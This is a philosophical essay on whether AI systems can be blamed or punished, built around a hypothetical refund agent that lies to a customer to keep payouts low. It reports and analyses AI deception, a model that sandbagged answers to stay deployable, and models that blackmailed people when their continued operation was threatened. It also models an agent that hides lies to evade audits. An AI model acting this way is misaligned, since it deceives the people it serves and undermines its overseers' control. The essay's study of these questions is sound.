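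Ana may also have to defend herself. In *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025), participants who judged scenarios in which AI systems behaved badly also faulted the users, for instance for not understanding the system's limits or not walking away. By protesting, Ana rejects the suggestion that she was foolish to believe the company's own agent.

It is less clear that the agent has to be the target. The pedestrians object to a ranking of goals, and somebody at the car company chose that ranking or failed to prevent it. Ana's agent likewise got its goal of low payouts from a company, so a protest against the agent alone would leave out much of what was wrong. If the agent had lied in violation of the company's explicit and well-enforced rules, there would be more reason to single out its conduct.

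Blame also signals what the blamer stands for. When someone angrily objects to a racist joke about a colleague, the colleague learns that they have an ally, and everyone present learns something about the person objecting. Altehenger and Menges follow the philosophers David Shoemaker and Manuel Vargas, who point out that people mostly blame wrongdoers in their absence. Those who hear such blame can learn from it even if the wrongdoer never does. Blame is also hard to fake because it tends to be automatic. Altehenger and Menges expect this signal to become more important as AI systems take over work that people used to do. In their example, a robot waiter serves white customers first, and other diners would want to show that they reject this.

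If Ana's friend is outraged at the agent's lie, Ana learns that the friend takes honesty seriously and believes her. But the signal is probably weaker than it would be with a human liar, because condemning an agent doesn't risk a quarrel or a lost friendship, as rebuking a colleague does. Customers would likewise learn little about how much the company values honesty if it condemned the agent.

### Withdrawing trust

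The last function of blame is managing relationships. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon understands blame as recognising that someone has damaged a relationship and changing one's attitudes towards them accordingly. The relationship need not be close or equal. Altehenger and Menges describe an employer who finds that his butler has been careless with the staff plan and gives the task to somebody else. Scanlon's own example is a ferry company that loses its licence after a fatal accident. On his account, something can take part in a relationship if it can make decisions and can conform to the relationship's standards regularly and not by accident. Altehenger and Menges think that many AI systems meet this condition, and that users can respond to a breach by relying on the system less or replacing it.

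Deception strengthens this function most. The agent succeeded because Ana trusted it, and withdrawing that trust removes its means of doing so again. She doesn't need the agent to understand her, admit anything or feel sorry, and her response gives it no new chance to explain away what it did. One participant in *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* reacted to a misbehaving system in the same way: "I would have actually gone to another model".

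Ana must still decide what to stop trusting. Closing the chat achieves little if the next conversation runs on the same model with the same incentive. Refusing to use any language model would be excessive, since some models in the customer-service benchmark stayed honest. It makes more sense to distrust this model in this role, or the company's refund service as a whole. She could insist that a person confirm in writing that her claim exists. She could gradually trust the service again if independent checks showed that it told customers the truth when a lie would have saved money.

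This may not be blame, because people also stop relying on a clock that runs slow. In one of Altehenger and Menges's own examples, a system that is supposed to spend donations efficiently picks a very inefficient programme, which may be nothing worse than poor judgement. Their butler example suggests a better criterion, which is whether the agent had the priorities that others could reasonably expect of it. In the honest-error variant, Ana should think less of the agent's competence. In the original story, she should also conclude that it puts low payouts above telling her the truth. That is closer to losing trust in a person, although she could reach this conclusion with a wholly objective attitude towards the agent and no resentment.

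### Blame that is useful but doesn't fit

Good effects don't make blame fitting, any more than a bribe makes it fitting to fear a harmless spider. Altehenger and Menges accept that blame is fully appropriate only if its target is blameworthy, and they leave open whether AI systems can be. But they point out that the usual moral objection to blaming the innocent is that blame hurts them unfairly. If blame can't hurt an AI system, that objection doesn't apply, and blaming the system may be justified overall even if it isn't blameworthy. Similarly, they suggest that blaming children may sometimes be permissible because it has good consequences.

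This reply deals with unfairness but not with error. If Ana resents the agent for its contempt and it has none, she is mistaken about the agent, even if her resentment benefits someone. The mistake also matters in practice, because some of the benefits depend on people believing that the blame fits. Her friend's outrage is informative because it is spontaneous. If the friend thought the agent was no more blameworthy than a parking meter and only acted outraged to comfort her, Ana would learn less from the outrage once she noticed the pretense.

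The other functions are less vulnerable, because Ana can withdraw her trust, report the lie and insist that her claim was valid without believing that the agent has contempt for her. If an AI system can be blameworthy in the attributability sense, as Altehenger and Menges argue elsewhere with Peter Schulte, disapproval of the agent's dishonesty would also be fitting. The case for useful but unfitting blame is therefore weakest for resentment, which people find hardest to give up.

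Goetze argues that blaming a machine achieves little. In Goetze's view, blame aims to make wrongdoers acknowledge the moral reasons they ignored and do better next time, usually by making them feel bad. An autonomous system isn't sensitive to moral reasons and can't feel bad, so blaming it may relieve the blamer's feelings but is otherwise "merely shouting into the void". Goetze calls holding a computer responsible "pointless theatre" and compares it to the Persian king Xerxes having the sea whipped for bad weather.

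Even if blaming the agent is theatre, other customers may hear Ana's complaint and check their own claims, and the company may hear it and change the agent's training. Goetze is right that the agent may not understand the complaint as a moral one, but wrong to conclude that only Ana's feelings are at stake. It is harder for Altehenger and Menges to show that blaming the agent adds anything Ana couldn't get by condemning the lie and complaining to the company. Their examples show that blaming a machine can do some good, but rarely that it does more good than the alternatives.

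### Whether blaming the machine shields people

Blaming a machine could also shield the people behind it. Wasserziehr, in *Don't blame AI for its mistakes*, argues that the more people humanise AI systems, the easier it becomes for their creators to dodge responsibility. Altehenger and Menges call the worry valid and make three points in reply. Other reasons can outweigh the reason to blame an AI system, so sometimes people should blame only the designer or the company. Sometimes no human is blameworthy, so there is nobody to shield. And sometimes blaming the system may be worthwhile anyway, for example when a victim needs immediate support and the real culprit is out of reach.

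Empirical research can partly answer how often blaming a machine reduces the blame placed on people. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases where generative AI had contributed to unintended harm. Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the company running the system, the person using it and the system itself. The researchers then told them that the system could not legally bear fault and asked them to divide it again. Of the 190 participants whose answers passed the checks, 36 percent had assigned some fault to the system. One assigned the system 65 percent of the fault for deleting business data and placed no separate blame on the company, since "it wasn't directly involved in the deletion".

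When participants could no longer assign fault to the system, they often didn't shift its share to the company. Three participants had each assigned 10 percent of the fault to the victim, 40 to the company, 35 to the user and 15 to the system. One moved the system's 15 points to the company. Another divided them among the other three in proportion to their existing shares. The third raised the victim's share to 25 percent and the user's to 45, and lowered the company's to 30.

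In 71 of the 97 verdicts that had blamed the system, at least part of the system's share went to the victim or the user rather than the company. This count includes participants who, like the second one, only scaled up the remaining shares, which leaves everyone's relative blame unchanged. In 26 of the 95 verdicts where the comparison was possible, the victim or the user received more than scaling up would explain, which is better evidence that participants were shifting fault away from the company.

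The experiment's results count against assuming that blame for a machine will automatically pass to the company that runs it. If Ana wants the company to answer for the lie, she has to say that the company trained the agent to keep payouts low and let it handle her claim unchecked. The experiment doesn't show that blaming the machine caused people to go easy on the company, because every participant could blame the machine at first, and nobody knows how they would have divided the fault if they had never had that option. The cases also involved no deliberate deception, and a jury that read the log of Ana's agent might be less inclined to fault Ana.

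## Whether an AI system can be punished

Ana can blame the refund agent without doing anything to it, but punishing it requires doing something to it. Deleting the agent after reading its log would not be enough, even if someone called it a punishment or an execution, because companies delete old software every day and nobody thinks they are punishing it.

### What would make deletion a punishment

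The deletion would be a punishment only if it were harsh treatment that responded to the agent's wrongdoing and expressed condemnation of it. Most of what companies do to misbehaving systems has another purpose. Repair corrects a fault, retraining changes future behaviour, restrictions such as removing the agent's access to claim files limit the damage it can do, and a shutdown stops it altogether. The company might do any of these things in the honest-error variant too, where the agent deceived nobody. Quarantine similarly deprives people of liberty without condemning them for being infectious.

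Suppose the agent has already served its last customer and the company plans to delete it in a month anyway, so retraining or restricting it would be pointless. If the company deleted it today because of what it did to Ana, and said so publicly, the deletion would meet every condition for punishment except perhaps harshness. Retraining could meet the same conditions if the company imposed it as a public rebuke. But to count as punishment, either measure would also have to be bad for the agent, and most of the disagreement is about whether anything can be bad for it.

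The legal definition is narrower. Abbott and Sarch (2019), in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, follow H. L. A. Hart, who held that punishment must also be for an offence against legal rules and be imposed by a legal authority. On this definition, only a court could punish the agent. Engineers use the word more loosely, to include treatment that involves no condemnation. Ungless, Horne and Ross (2025), in *Till I can get my satisfaction*, point out that "punishment" in some research means only conditioning by negative signals, such as minus points or a drain on a robot's power.

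### Sparrow's argument from suffering

The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. It makes no targeting error. It may have calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much, or it may have wanted to frighten other soldiers. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime. Sparrow asks whether the machine could stand trial instead, and argues that it could not:

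1. Something is morally responsible only if it is an appropriate target of blame or praise, and so of punishment or reward.
2. Nothing is an appropriate target of punishment unless we can imagine punishing it.
3. Punishment requires its target to suffer, in a way that people find morally compelling.
4. Existing machines cannot suffer in this way.
5. So existing machines are not morally responsible.

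Sparrow considers docking a machine's wages, restraining it, giving it electric shocks through its damage sensors and destroying it. These might satisfy a desire for revenge, but he doubts that they would be punishment. If a grieving relative asked whether the machine had suffered enough, it would not help to reply that its gears lacked oil or that it had missed its online chess. As a test, he proposes that people who punish a machine and then learn that a different one dropped the bomb should feel that they have seriously wronged the machine they punished and owe it recompense. If the company deleted Ana's agent for lying and then discovered that the agent had only repeated a clerk's mistaken entry, most people would think that the company had wasted a working program, but not that it owed the program anything.

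The first premise is doubtful. Suppose a person understands other people's feelings perfectly well, has lost all capacity for distress, and contemptuously cheats a friend. Nothing could make this person suffer, but the friend's resentment would still seem fitting. So an inability to suffer may rule out punishment without ruling out blame. Altehenger and colleagues also distinguish blame from punishment when they argue that the taxi Tesber is blameworthy.

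Sparrow assumes the third premise without arguing for it. Kneer and Christen (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, read him as relying on a retributive view of punishment, though he says only that the most plausible accounts involve suffering. Abbott and Sarch reply that Hart's definition requires only treatment that is "normally considered unpleasant". They mention the Norwegian mass murderer Anders Breivik, whose prison sentence was still a punishment even though he wanted it for political reasons. But prison takes away a person's liberty whether or not they mind, so the example doesn't show whether an AI system has anything comparable to lose.

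On the fourth premise, Sparrow believes machines will never suffer in the required way, but he doesn't try to prove it. He also requires a machine to express its suffering well enough that people would feel sympathy and grief for it. This requirement made the standard very hard to meet in 2007. A language model can now describe agony fluently because it has learned from human writing, so these descriptions are poor evidence that it suffers.

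### Frustrated goals without feelings

Perhaps treatment can be bad for an AI system even if the system feels nothing. Many people think that a man whose friends secretly despise him is worse off for it, even if he never finds out. But he can feel, so his case may not show that treatment can be bad for something that can't.

Abbott and Sarch describe two views of what it takes to have interests. Philippa Foot held that living things do well or badly according to the functions of their form of life, so drought is bad for a tree even though the tree feels nothing. An AI system also has functions, so it might have interests in this thin sense. Joel Feinberg held that interests are made of desires and aims, which presuppose something like belief, so a tree has none. Abbott and Sarch think that AI systems have no interests in Feinberg's sense either, because they lack cognitive awareness. Someone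 who accepts that Tesber has real desires might disagree.

Neither view makes it easy to punish Ana's agent. If the agent's function is to handle refunds correctly, then on a view like Foot's, retraining it to be honest would be good for it, much as water is good for a tree. If its interests come from its desires, the company would have to frustrate its goal of low payouts to punish it. Deletion might not do that, because a replacement might keep payouts just as low. Retraining might remove the goal rather than frustrate it.

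The company would most clearly frustrate the agent by paying Ana. But that alone would not be punishment, just as making a thief return stolen money is not punishment, however much the thief minds. To punish the agent by frustrating it, the company would have to do more than put things right, for example by giving other customers extra money to express condemnation of the lie. This might be punishment without suffering, so it would not satisfy a retributivist who thinks the agent deserves to suffer.

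### Guilt, reform and training

Zac Cogley, in *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, an essay in The Gradient, argues that future military robots could deserve blame without being able to feel pain. Such robots will make mistakes, so they will need some way to learn from criticism, which Cogley calls "machine guilt". This state represents the robot's wrongdoing and its seriousness, and makes the robot revise how it evaluates its options, but it need not be unpleasant. A robot with machine guilt could acknowledge its fault and tell its critics what it was changing, and Cogley thinks this is enough for it to deserve blame.

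Cogley concedes that treatment that does no harm isn't strictly punishment, and uses the term "punishment*" for disabling or destroying a robot in a way that expresses condemnation. Punishment* might still achieve what people want from punishment. If people need to suffer because painful guilt improves them, a robot could improve without the pain. And if wrongdoers are meant to suffer because others enjoy hurting them, that is a bad reason to punish humans too.

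A retributivist can reject both explanations. Someone may believe that a murderer deserves to suffer while taking no pleasure in the suffering and expecting no improvement from it. For that person, punishment* leaves out the most important part of punishment, which is deserved suffering.

Cogley also asks why designers shouldn't just make robots revise themselves as soon as someone tells them they did wrong, and accepts that people might then have no need to punish* them. A further problem in Ana's case is that an agent that deceives customers might also fake machine guilt to protect its goal.

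Reform differs from training in how the change comes about. A fraudster reforms by coming to understand why fraud is wrong and acting on that understanding. If surgeons removed his ability to lie, he would become harmless, but we wouldn't say he had reformed. Retraining is more like the surgery when it adjusts an agent's weights until the lies stop, regardless of what the agent thinks of the reasons against lying. If the agent instead read how its lie had harmed Ana and told later customers the truth because of it, that would be much closer to reform, but nobody would have had to treat the agent harshly. The agent could not reform at all if the company destroyed it.

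### Deterring a system that weighs detection

Deterrence depends on what an agent expects. Joanna Bryson's *How Do We Hold AI Itself Accountable* maintains that artefacts "cannot be dissuaded by human justice", which developed for societies of organisms like us. Abbott and Sarch also think that current AI systems won't respond to criminal penalties, though they allow that responsive ones are possible. Courts face a related problem with orders, which they normally back up with a penalty for contempt. Lemley and Casey (2019) point out in *Remedies for Robots* that even ordering a robot to stop doing something can be difficult.

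However, an agent that lies only when it expects no audit already responds to the chance of detection. Suppose Ana's agent cares only about keeping payouts low, and each lie has a one-in-ten chance of being discovered. Telling Ana the truth costs 3,000 euros. The company announces that whenever it discovers a lie, it will pay the customer and give another 30,000 euros to other customers. A lie now costs 3,300 euros on average, so the agent does better by telling the truth. But if it can halve the chance of detection, the average cost of a lie falls to 1,650 euros, which is less than the cost of telling the truth. A heavier penalty also gives the agent more reason to hide its lies.

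A threat can deter an agent only if it concerns something the agent cares about. The threat of deletion would deter Ana's agent only if the agent wanted to keep existing or thought it had to exist to achieve its goal. Even then, the agent might respond in the wrong way. In OpenAI's confession experiments, a model deliberately gave wrong answers to stay below a score that would have ruled out its deployment.

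It is less clear whether punishing one model would deter later ones. Peter Asaro, whom Abbott and Sarch discuss, argues that deterrence requires agents to recognise that their choices resemble those of others who were punished. A language model could learn from news reports that a company had deleted an earlier model for lying. To be deterred, it would also have to expect the same treatment and care about avoiding it. It might also learn from the same reports how the earlier model was caught.

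Abbott and Sarch see more promise in deterring humans. If a court destroys a profitable system, its owner loses money, so developers and owners have a reason to prevent serious harm. But this works by threatening people's income, which a fine on the company would also do.

### Revenge for the victim's sake

In *Revenge against Robots*, Mulligan (2018) focuses on what punishing a robot could do for its victim. She imagines a society in which a charity promptly and generously compensates a pedestrian hit by a car, while the driver walks away. The pedestrian may still feel frustrated. Mulligan thinks the pedestrian lacks "satisfaction", which restores the victim's standing in relation to the wrongdoer. Revenge aims at this satisfaction, whereas retribution concerns what the wrongdoer deserves.

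Suppose a gardening robot learns from some unusual experience to break windows instead of pruning bushes. No other robot of its kind does this, and its programmers can't explain it. Mulligan holds that the robot is then the proximate cause of the damage, and that being upset with it is as rational as being upset with a dog for biting the mailman. Victims can't simply choose to get their satisfaction from somebody else, such as the manufacturer.

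She also doesn't think it matters whether the robot is blameworthy. She argues that it is either as blameworthy as a human or like a rock, which neither deserves nor fails to deserve any treatment. In both cases, its moral status gives no reason to spare it. But her own comparison with dogs shows a third possibility, because a dog isn't morally blameworthy but can be hurt. Her argument therefore depends on her assumption that robots feel nothing.

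Mulligan suggests that owners might have to forfeit dangerous robots, or that somebody could erase a robot's memory and make it relearn how to behave. She expects victims to get the most satisfaction from "noxal surrender", an early medieval practice of handing over an animal or object that had killed someone to the victim's family. A robot's victim could keep the robot or smash it with a baseball bat.

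The psychological evidence Mulligan cites is mixed. One study found that revenge was satisfying when its targets recognised that their own actions had led to their suffering. Another found that punishing people can keep the punisher thinking about them. A robot may be unable to recognise its wrong in a way people appreciate, so Mulligan wants an authority or the public to recognise the wrong formally. But that recognition might then help the victim more than the punishment does. If a court ruled that Ana's claim was valid and that the agent had lied to her, the ruling could restore her standing even if the agent kept running.

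Surrender also works better for a gardening robot than for a refund agent. Ungless and colleagues find it unclear how Mulligan's methods would apply to AI without a body. The company could give Ana one copy of the agent to delete and keep running thousands of others.

### Criminal courts and the responsible person

The legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy is probably the best-known defender of putting AI systems within reach of the criminal law. Hallevy (2010), in *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities*, sets out three models of liability:

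- In perpetration via another, a person uses the system as an innocent instrument, as an adult might use a small child to deliver drugs. If a manager had set up Ana's agent to defraud customers, the manager would be guilty.
- In the natural-probable-consequence model, programmers or users answer for an offence that they should have foreseen. They may have been careless, or they may have planned a different offence.
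- In direct liability, the system itself is guilty if it meets all the requirements of the offence, including the mental ones.

Hallevy's *Punishibility of Artificial Intelligence Technology* lists four purposes of sentencing: retribution, deterrence, rehabilitation and incapacitation. He proposes adapting human sentences to AI systems, so that a court could order deletion instead of the death penalty, or work for the public good instead of community service. In an interview excerpted in Afflictor's *I Don’t Think That Imprisonment For Robots Would Be Effective*, Hallevy says that courts can impose any human punishment on a robot with some "fine-tuning adjustments", as they do with corporations.

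These sentences might incapacitate an AI system, but it is hard to see how they would give it what it deserves. If a court made Ana's agent process claims for a charity, the agent would do much the same work as before. The company would bear most of the burden because it would lose the agent's services for a while.

Abbott and Sarch consider the cases where punishing AI looks most reasonable. In what they call "Hard AI Crimes", a machine does something that would be a crime if a person did it, but no identifiable person is criminally culpable. They discuss the Random Darknet Shopper, an art project that spent $100 in bitcoin a week on an online market. Swiss police seized the project after it bought Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport. The artists were easy to identify, but Abbott and Sarch imagine a similar program that people around the world helped to write, or one that learned to buy drugs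 although nobody could reasonably have foreseen it.

Some scholars argue that a court could punish an AI system without abandoning the principles of criminal law, which already allows corporations to be punished. Punishment might deter developers and reassure victims that the state takes their rights seriously. A court might also convict a system without punishing it, which would avoid the question of whether it can suffer.

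But Abbott and Sarch conclude that the drawbacks of punishing an AI system are too great. Punishment may harm innocent owners and users, and may suggest that the system is a responsible actor on a par with a human being. Courts would also have to treat the system as a legal person and find a way to attribute a guilty mind to it. Even if it had only legal duties at first, they fear "rights creep", in which it gradually acquires rights as corporations have. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) is more optimistic that societies can separate the parts of personhood, for example by creating an "individual" that can face sanctions over AI contracts.

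Abbott and Sarch would instead designate a "Responsible Person" for each system. For a commercial product, this would by default be the manufacturer or supplier. For other systems it would be the owner, or the developer if there is no owner, or the user if nobody can identify a developer. The law would give this person duties of supervision and care, with criminal penalties for neglecting them. Abbott and Sarch have serious reservations about criminal liability without fault, and generally prefer civil liability, perhaps with a compensation fund. They say that a responsible person within a company should be an executive, so that the company can't make a junior employee the scapegoat.

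In Ana's case, the responsible person would have to show that they had reasonably supervised an agent that the company had trained to keep payouts low. If convicted, that person would be convicted of negligence, not of the agent's lie. If the supervision had been faultless, Ana might get compensation, but nobody would deserve punishment.

### If the system might suffer

Mulligan, Cogley, and Abbott and Sarch all assume that the systems they discuss feel nothing. Nobody can be sure this will be true of every future system. If an AI system can't suffer, retribution fails, because no treatment can give it the suffering it supposedly deserves. If it can suffer, retribution becomes possible, but people would then be hurting something they can wrong. Sparrow noticed a version of this problem with military robots. Robots that could suffer punishment would be moral persons, so sending them to war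 in place of soldiers would still put moral persons in danger.

A system that can suffer can be treated cruelly, but retribution also requires it to be blameworthy. If someone gives each property a 50% chance and treats the two as independent, harsh treatment has a 25% chance of making a guilty system suffer, a 25% chance of making an innocent one suffer, and a 50% chance of causing no suffering. Anyone who thinks hurting the innocent is worse than letting the guilty go should not punish at those odds.

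Cogley would avoid the dilemma by building robots without the mechanisms that underlie pain in animals, such as receptors for extreme heat. This is less helpful for language models, because they have no such receptors to leave out and nobody knows which of their internal states, if any, would amount to suffering.

If people treated an AI system harshly for some other reason, such as deterrence, they would need safeguards like those for human defendants. They would have to establish that the system had deceived someone and not just made a mistake, limit the severity of the treatment, and avoid imposing it on an innocent copy or successor. They should also prefer reversible measures. For instance, the company could store the agent's weights in case the evidence against it turned out to be wrong.

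### Rights as a way to avoid conflict

People may have reasons for restraint even if AI systems feel nothing. *Prudential rights for strategically capable AI* (2026) argues that, for their own safety, humans should limit how they coerce, delete and use some systems. It gives two reasons. In tests designed to put leading models under pressure, some deceived or blackmailed people when something threatened the models' goals or continued operation. Developers also should not expect to predict reliably what such complex systems will do, especially once the systems can tell when they are being tested. The paper concludes that if people keep deploying systems that can threaten or bargain, without credible means of control, granting those systems "quasi-rights" is a rational way to reduce the risk of conflict.

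Threatening to delete an AI system for lying could undermine deterrence by giving the system a reason to lie. If it expected tolerable treatment after admitting what it had done, it would have less to gain from hiding it. But the argument applies only above a certain level of risk. Ana's agent can mislead customers but has little to bargain with, so it probably falls below that level.

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, likewise expect that advanced AI systems will by default have goals that conflict with human ones, and that this could lead to catastrophic violence. They propose giving such systems basic private law rights as a foundation for regulating them. If these rights let an AI system own property, a court could take that property away, and Sparrow's idea of docking a machine's wages would be less fanciful.

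One objection to quasi-rights is that they reward power. *Beyond Control* acknowledges that we don't let thieves keep what they steal just because they could steal it. It replies that governments are far stronger than thieves, and would have to bargain with equally strong thieves. That may be true, but granting rights on this basis gives an AI system a reason to become dangerous enough to bargain with. Quasi-rights would be less likely to encourage blackmail if people granted them before any threat and refused to extend them in response to one.

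## Danaher's argument for a retribution gap, and its critics

If nothing done to Ana's refund agent could be deserved punishment, people who want someone punished will turn to the company that runs it and the engineers who trained it. Often one of them will deserve blame, but sometimes a machine may cause harm for which no one can justly be held responsible. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, after Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004).

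Matthias starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control. Someone who burns down their house with a normal candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. This rule doesn't fit a machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory. Suppose an office lift adapts to the building's traffic and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting and a lot of money is lost. Its users did nothing wrong, and the manufacturer couldn't have predicted what the lift would learn. Nor is the mistake a defect in the usual sense, because a machine that learns by trial and error has to make errors. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or live with the responsibility gap. Almost twenty years later, he told The Irish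 Times (2023) that there was still no accepted solution and that the gap was widening.

Danaher writes about the wish to see someone punished for the damage, whereas he thinks Matthias was mainly concerned with who will pay for it.

### The argument in six steps

Danaher limits his argument to robots with a high degree of "autonomous power", the ability to act without human control. A remotely piloted drone has none, a landmine has very little and a self-driving car has a good deal. By retributive blame, he means blame that treats its target as deserving punishment in proportion to the wrong. Such blame is appropriate only if the target intended the harm, or was reckless or grossly negligent about it. Ordinary carelessness isn't enough. The argument in Danaher's article runs:

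1. When an agent causes a morally harmful outcome, people look for someone to blame retributively, either that agent or somebody responsible for it. Many philosophers think they are right to do so.
2. As robots spread, they will cause more and more such outcomes.
3. So people will want to blame robots, or their manufacturers and programmers, retributively.
4. But neither the robots nor these people will be appropriate targets.
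5. If people look for an appropriate target and there is none, there is a retribution gap.
6. So the spread of robots will create a retribution gap.

Robots are often safer than the people they replace, which might cast doubt on the second step. Danaher replies that even very safe robots will cause some harm, and more of it as they take on more activities. His argument doesn't require total harm to rise. Even if self-driving cars cut road deaths in half, more of the bereaved might have no driver to blame.

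### Whether people want a culprit

Danaher supports the first step with evidence from psychology. People tend to see agency where there is none, perhaps because the human brain reacts to anything that seems to move by itself. Some researchers use this tendency to explain belief in spirits. Danaher's argument doesn't depend on this tendency, but the tendency suggests that people will readily treat harm by a robot as something the robot did.

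People also have a strong urge to punish. They punish and blame each other in every known human society, and in experiments they punish those who break a group's norms even when they lose something by doing so. Punishing seems to activate parts of the brain's reward circuit, so it probably feels good.

Finally, people punish according to what they think offenders deserve. Danaher bases this claim on a 2008 review by the psychologists Kevin Carlsmith and John Darley. *Why Do We Punish?*, a 2002 study they wrote with Robinson, shows how researchers can tell this motive from others. Someone who punishes according to desert should care about how serious the offence was and whether anything excuses it. For example, an embezzler who spends the money on a lavish life deserves more punishment than one who gives the same amount to the company's exploited overseas workers. A person whose aim is to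 deter others should give heavier sentences for crimes that are harder to detect.

Carlsmith and colleagues ran three studies, each with more than 300 participants. The sentences people chose depended heavily on how serious the offence was and hardly at all on how common or hard to detect it was. In the third study, participants said they strongly favoured deterrence, but their sentences seemed to depend only on what the offender deserved. The same three researchers had already found, in *Incapacitation and Just Deserts as Motives for Punishment* (2000), that people gave longer sentences for more serious offences but not to offenders more likely to reoffend. Jarrett (2006), in *An eye for an eye…*, reports a later study of 42 students in which Carlsmith found the same mismatch between what people say punishment is for and what they want to know before they punish.

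This research shows less than Danaher's argument needs. Carlsmith and colleagues asked what people want from punishment once it is clear that the offender is culpable, so their findings show how people treat a culprit, but not whether people insist on finding one. People who care so much about desert might even stop wanting punishment when they learn that nobody was at fault. Some experiments by the psychologist Mark Alicke, which Carlsmith and colleagues describe, are more relevant. People blamed a driver for an accident, rather than, say, an oil slick on the road, when the driver's errand was immoral but not when it was good. So people seem drawn to a blameworthy cause if there is one. Testing whether they keep looking for one when the cause is a machine requires experiments with machines.

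### Whether the robot or its makers could deserve it

A robot would be culpable only if it knew that its action could do harm and either intended the harm or was reckless or grossly negligent about it. Danaher gives several reasons to doubt that robots can meet this condition. Critics of AI have long denied that a programmed machine can have genuine beliefs and intentions, and some philosophers also require these states to be conscious. Danaher adds that AI works best when it doesn't imitate human thinking. A chess program that extracts strategies from enormous datasets may contain nothing that corresponds to a belief or an intention. Even a robot with beliefs and intentions might be insensitive to moral reasons.

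Danaher also points out that attempts to punish corporations tend to leave people dissatisfied. After the 2008 financial crisis, the public wanted individual bankers to suffer, and fines for the banks weren't enough.

Danaher's point about chess programs applies less well to language models, which learn from human writing and can put a plan into words before carrying it out. His point about corporations concerns what satisfies people, and a penalty can be deserved even if it satisfies nobody. The better reasons for exempting Ana's agent, examined in earlier sections, are that it may be unable to answer a moral demand and may be unable to suffer.

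Danaher sees two obstacles to blaming manufacturers and programmers. One is that learning robots will do things nobody intended or expected, especially when engineers assemble them from existing packages of code and release them among other complex programs. A maker who couldn't have expected the harm wasn't reckless about it.

The other is dilution. Even if the makers share some of the blame, it may be far too little to match the harm. Suppose sixty engineers worked on a robot that kills someone, and each of them made one slightly careless assumption. Each may deserve a reprimand, but sixty reprimands don't add up to the sentence a killer deserves, and giving any one engineer that sentence would be unjust.

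Danaher thinks it would be unfair to call building such a robot reckless in itself. We don't treat the makers of other useful devices this way, and retributivists in particular should object to giving people more than they deserve. He concludes only that an appropriate target for blame will become harder to find as robots become more autonomous, and he accepts that in some cases there will be one.

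Sætra (2021), in *Confounding Complexity of Machine Action*, rejects the idea that unpredictability excuses anyone. In his example, someone connects a gun to a program that picks 0 or 1 at random every minute, points the gun at the street, and lets it fire whenever the program picks 1. If the gun killed a passer-by, nobody would accept the owner's excuse that he had no idea when it would shoot.

But the owner knew exactly what kind of harm the gun would do, even if he couldn't predict when, so he was reckless by Danaher's own test. Sætra's reply to Matthias is more persuasive. Matthias argued that some machines unavoidably make errors as they learn, and Sætra answers that anyone who chooses a method that works by making errors is responsible for them. If a company sent a car onto public roads to learn driving by trial and error, it couldn't excuse a crash by saying it hadn't foreseen that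 particular one.

Sætra also thinks AlphaGo's programmers deserve credit for the program's win over the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, because they won through their skill at programming. They could not have predicted its moves or played nearly as well themselves. By the same reasoning, programmers could deserve blame for harm they didn't foresee, but only for programming badly. That fits Danaher's claim about dilution, because the blame for poor engineering may be much smaller than the blame for a killing. But Sætra's examples show that the gap is narrower than Matthias suggests, since makers can often foresee what kind of thing will go wrong, even if not when.

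### Why compensation is easier to arrange

Machines that learn can also leave their victims without compensation. A victim who sues for negligence normally has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it. Many legal tests also count only harm the defendant could reasonably have foreseen. If a robot learned to do something nobody expected, the victim may have nobody to sue.

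Danaher thinks the law can solve this problem with existing tools. Strict liability removes the need to prove that the harm was foreseeable, vicarious liability holds one party liable for what another does, and a social insurance fund can pay victims without anyone having to prove fault.

These solutions work because it doesn't much matter where compensation comes from. Ana would be no worse off if her 3,000 euros came from an insurer that had no part in what the refund agent did. But an insurer can't deserve punishment on somebody else's behalf. If a court sent one of the company's engineers to prison just because someone had to be punished, it would be punishing an innocent person.

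### Punishing the machine or its commander

People may fill the retribution gap themselves by treating the machine as the culprit. Danaher illustrates this with a scene from the BBC comedy *Fawlty Towers*, in which the hotel owner Basil Fawlty shouts at his broken-down car and then thrashes it with a branch. If people respond to robots this way, their desire for retribution will have an outlet.

Danaher doubts this will work reliably. People's willingness to blame a robot seems to depend on features such as how human it looks, and the makers of self-driving cars and military drones have little reason to make them look human. More importantly, a retributivist shouldn't be satisfied even if everyone else is, because people would only be tricking themselves into thinking they had found someone who deserved punishment.

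Language models have weakened the practical part of this reply. Ana's agent has no body, but it writes in the first person and can apologise, so it seems human enough to blame without anyone building it a face. Danaher's other point still stands. Viewers laugh at Basil because they know the car can't deserve a thrashing, even if giving it one makes him feel better.

Another proposal is to hold senior managers responsible for their robots, as military commanders are for their troops. Knowing the rule before they went into the business would encourage managers to be careful about what they released, and would make it fairer to punish them if something went wrong.

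Danaher answers with the case of Tomoyuki Yamashita, the Japanese general whom the United States tried and executed for war crimes that his troops committed in the Philippines during the Second World War. Communications had broken down, and Yamashita allegedly didn't know what his troops were doing. Many people think his punishment was unjust, and later versions of the doctrine are less strict. The same problem would arise with robot makers. A strict rule would lead courts to punish managers who don't deserve it, and a more lenient one would again leave some cases with nobody to punish.

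He adds that a strict rule could hold back useful inventions, such as cars that cause fewer deaths. It would also be hard to apply to a robot developed by a loose worldwide network of people, because the network has no commander.

Announcing the rule in advance doesn't solve the problem either. A warning gives managers the chance to avoid the risk, which makes a penalty less unfair. But if a manager took every reasonable precaution and a robot still killed someone, the warning would not make the manager culpable for the death.

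### Whether anything is missing

A retributivist can reply that there is no gap. If nobody is guilty, nobody is escaping deserved punishment, and justice does not require punishing anyone. According to Danaher's *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), the philosopher Daniel Tigard takes a similar view of responsibility gaps in general, holding that either some human is responsible for what the machine did or the demand for a responsible party is misguided.

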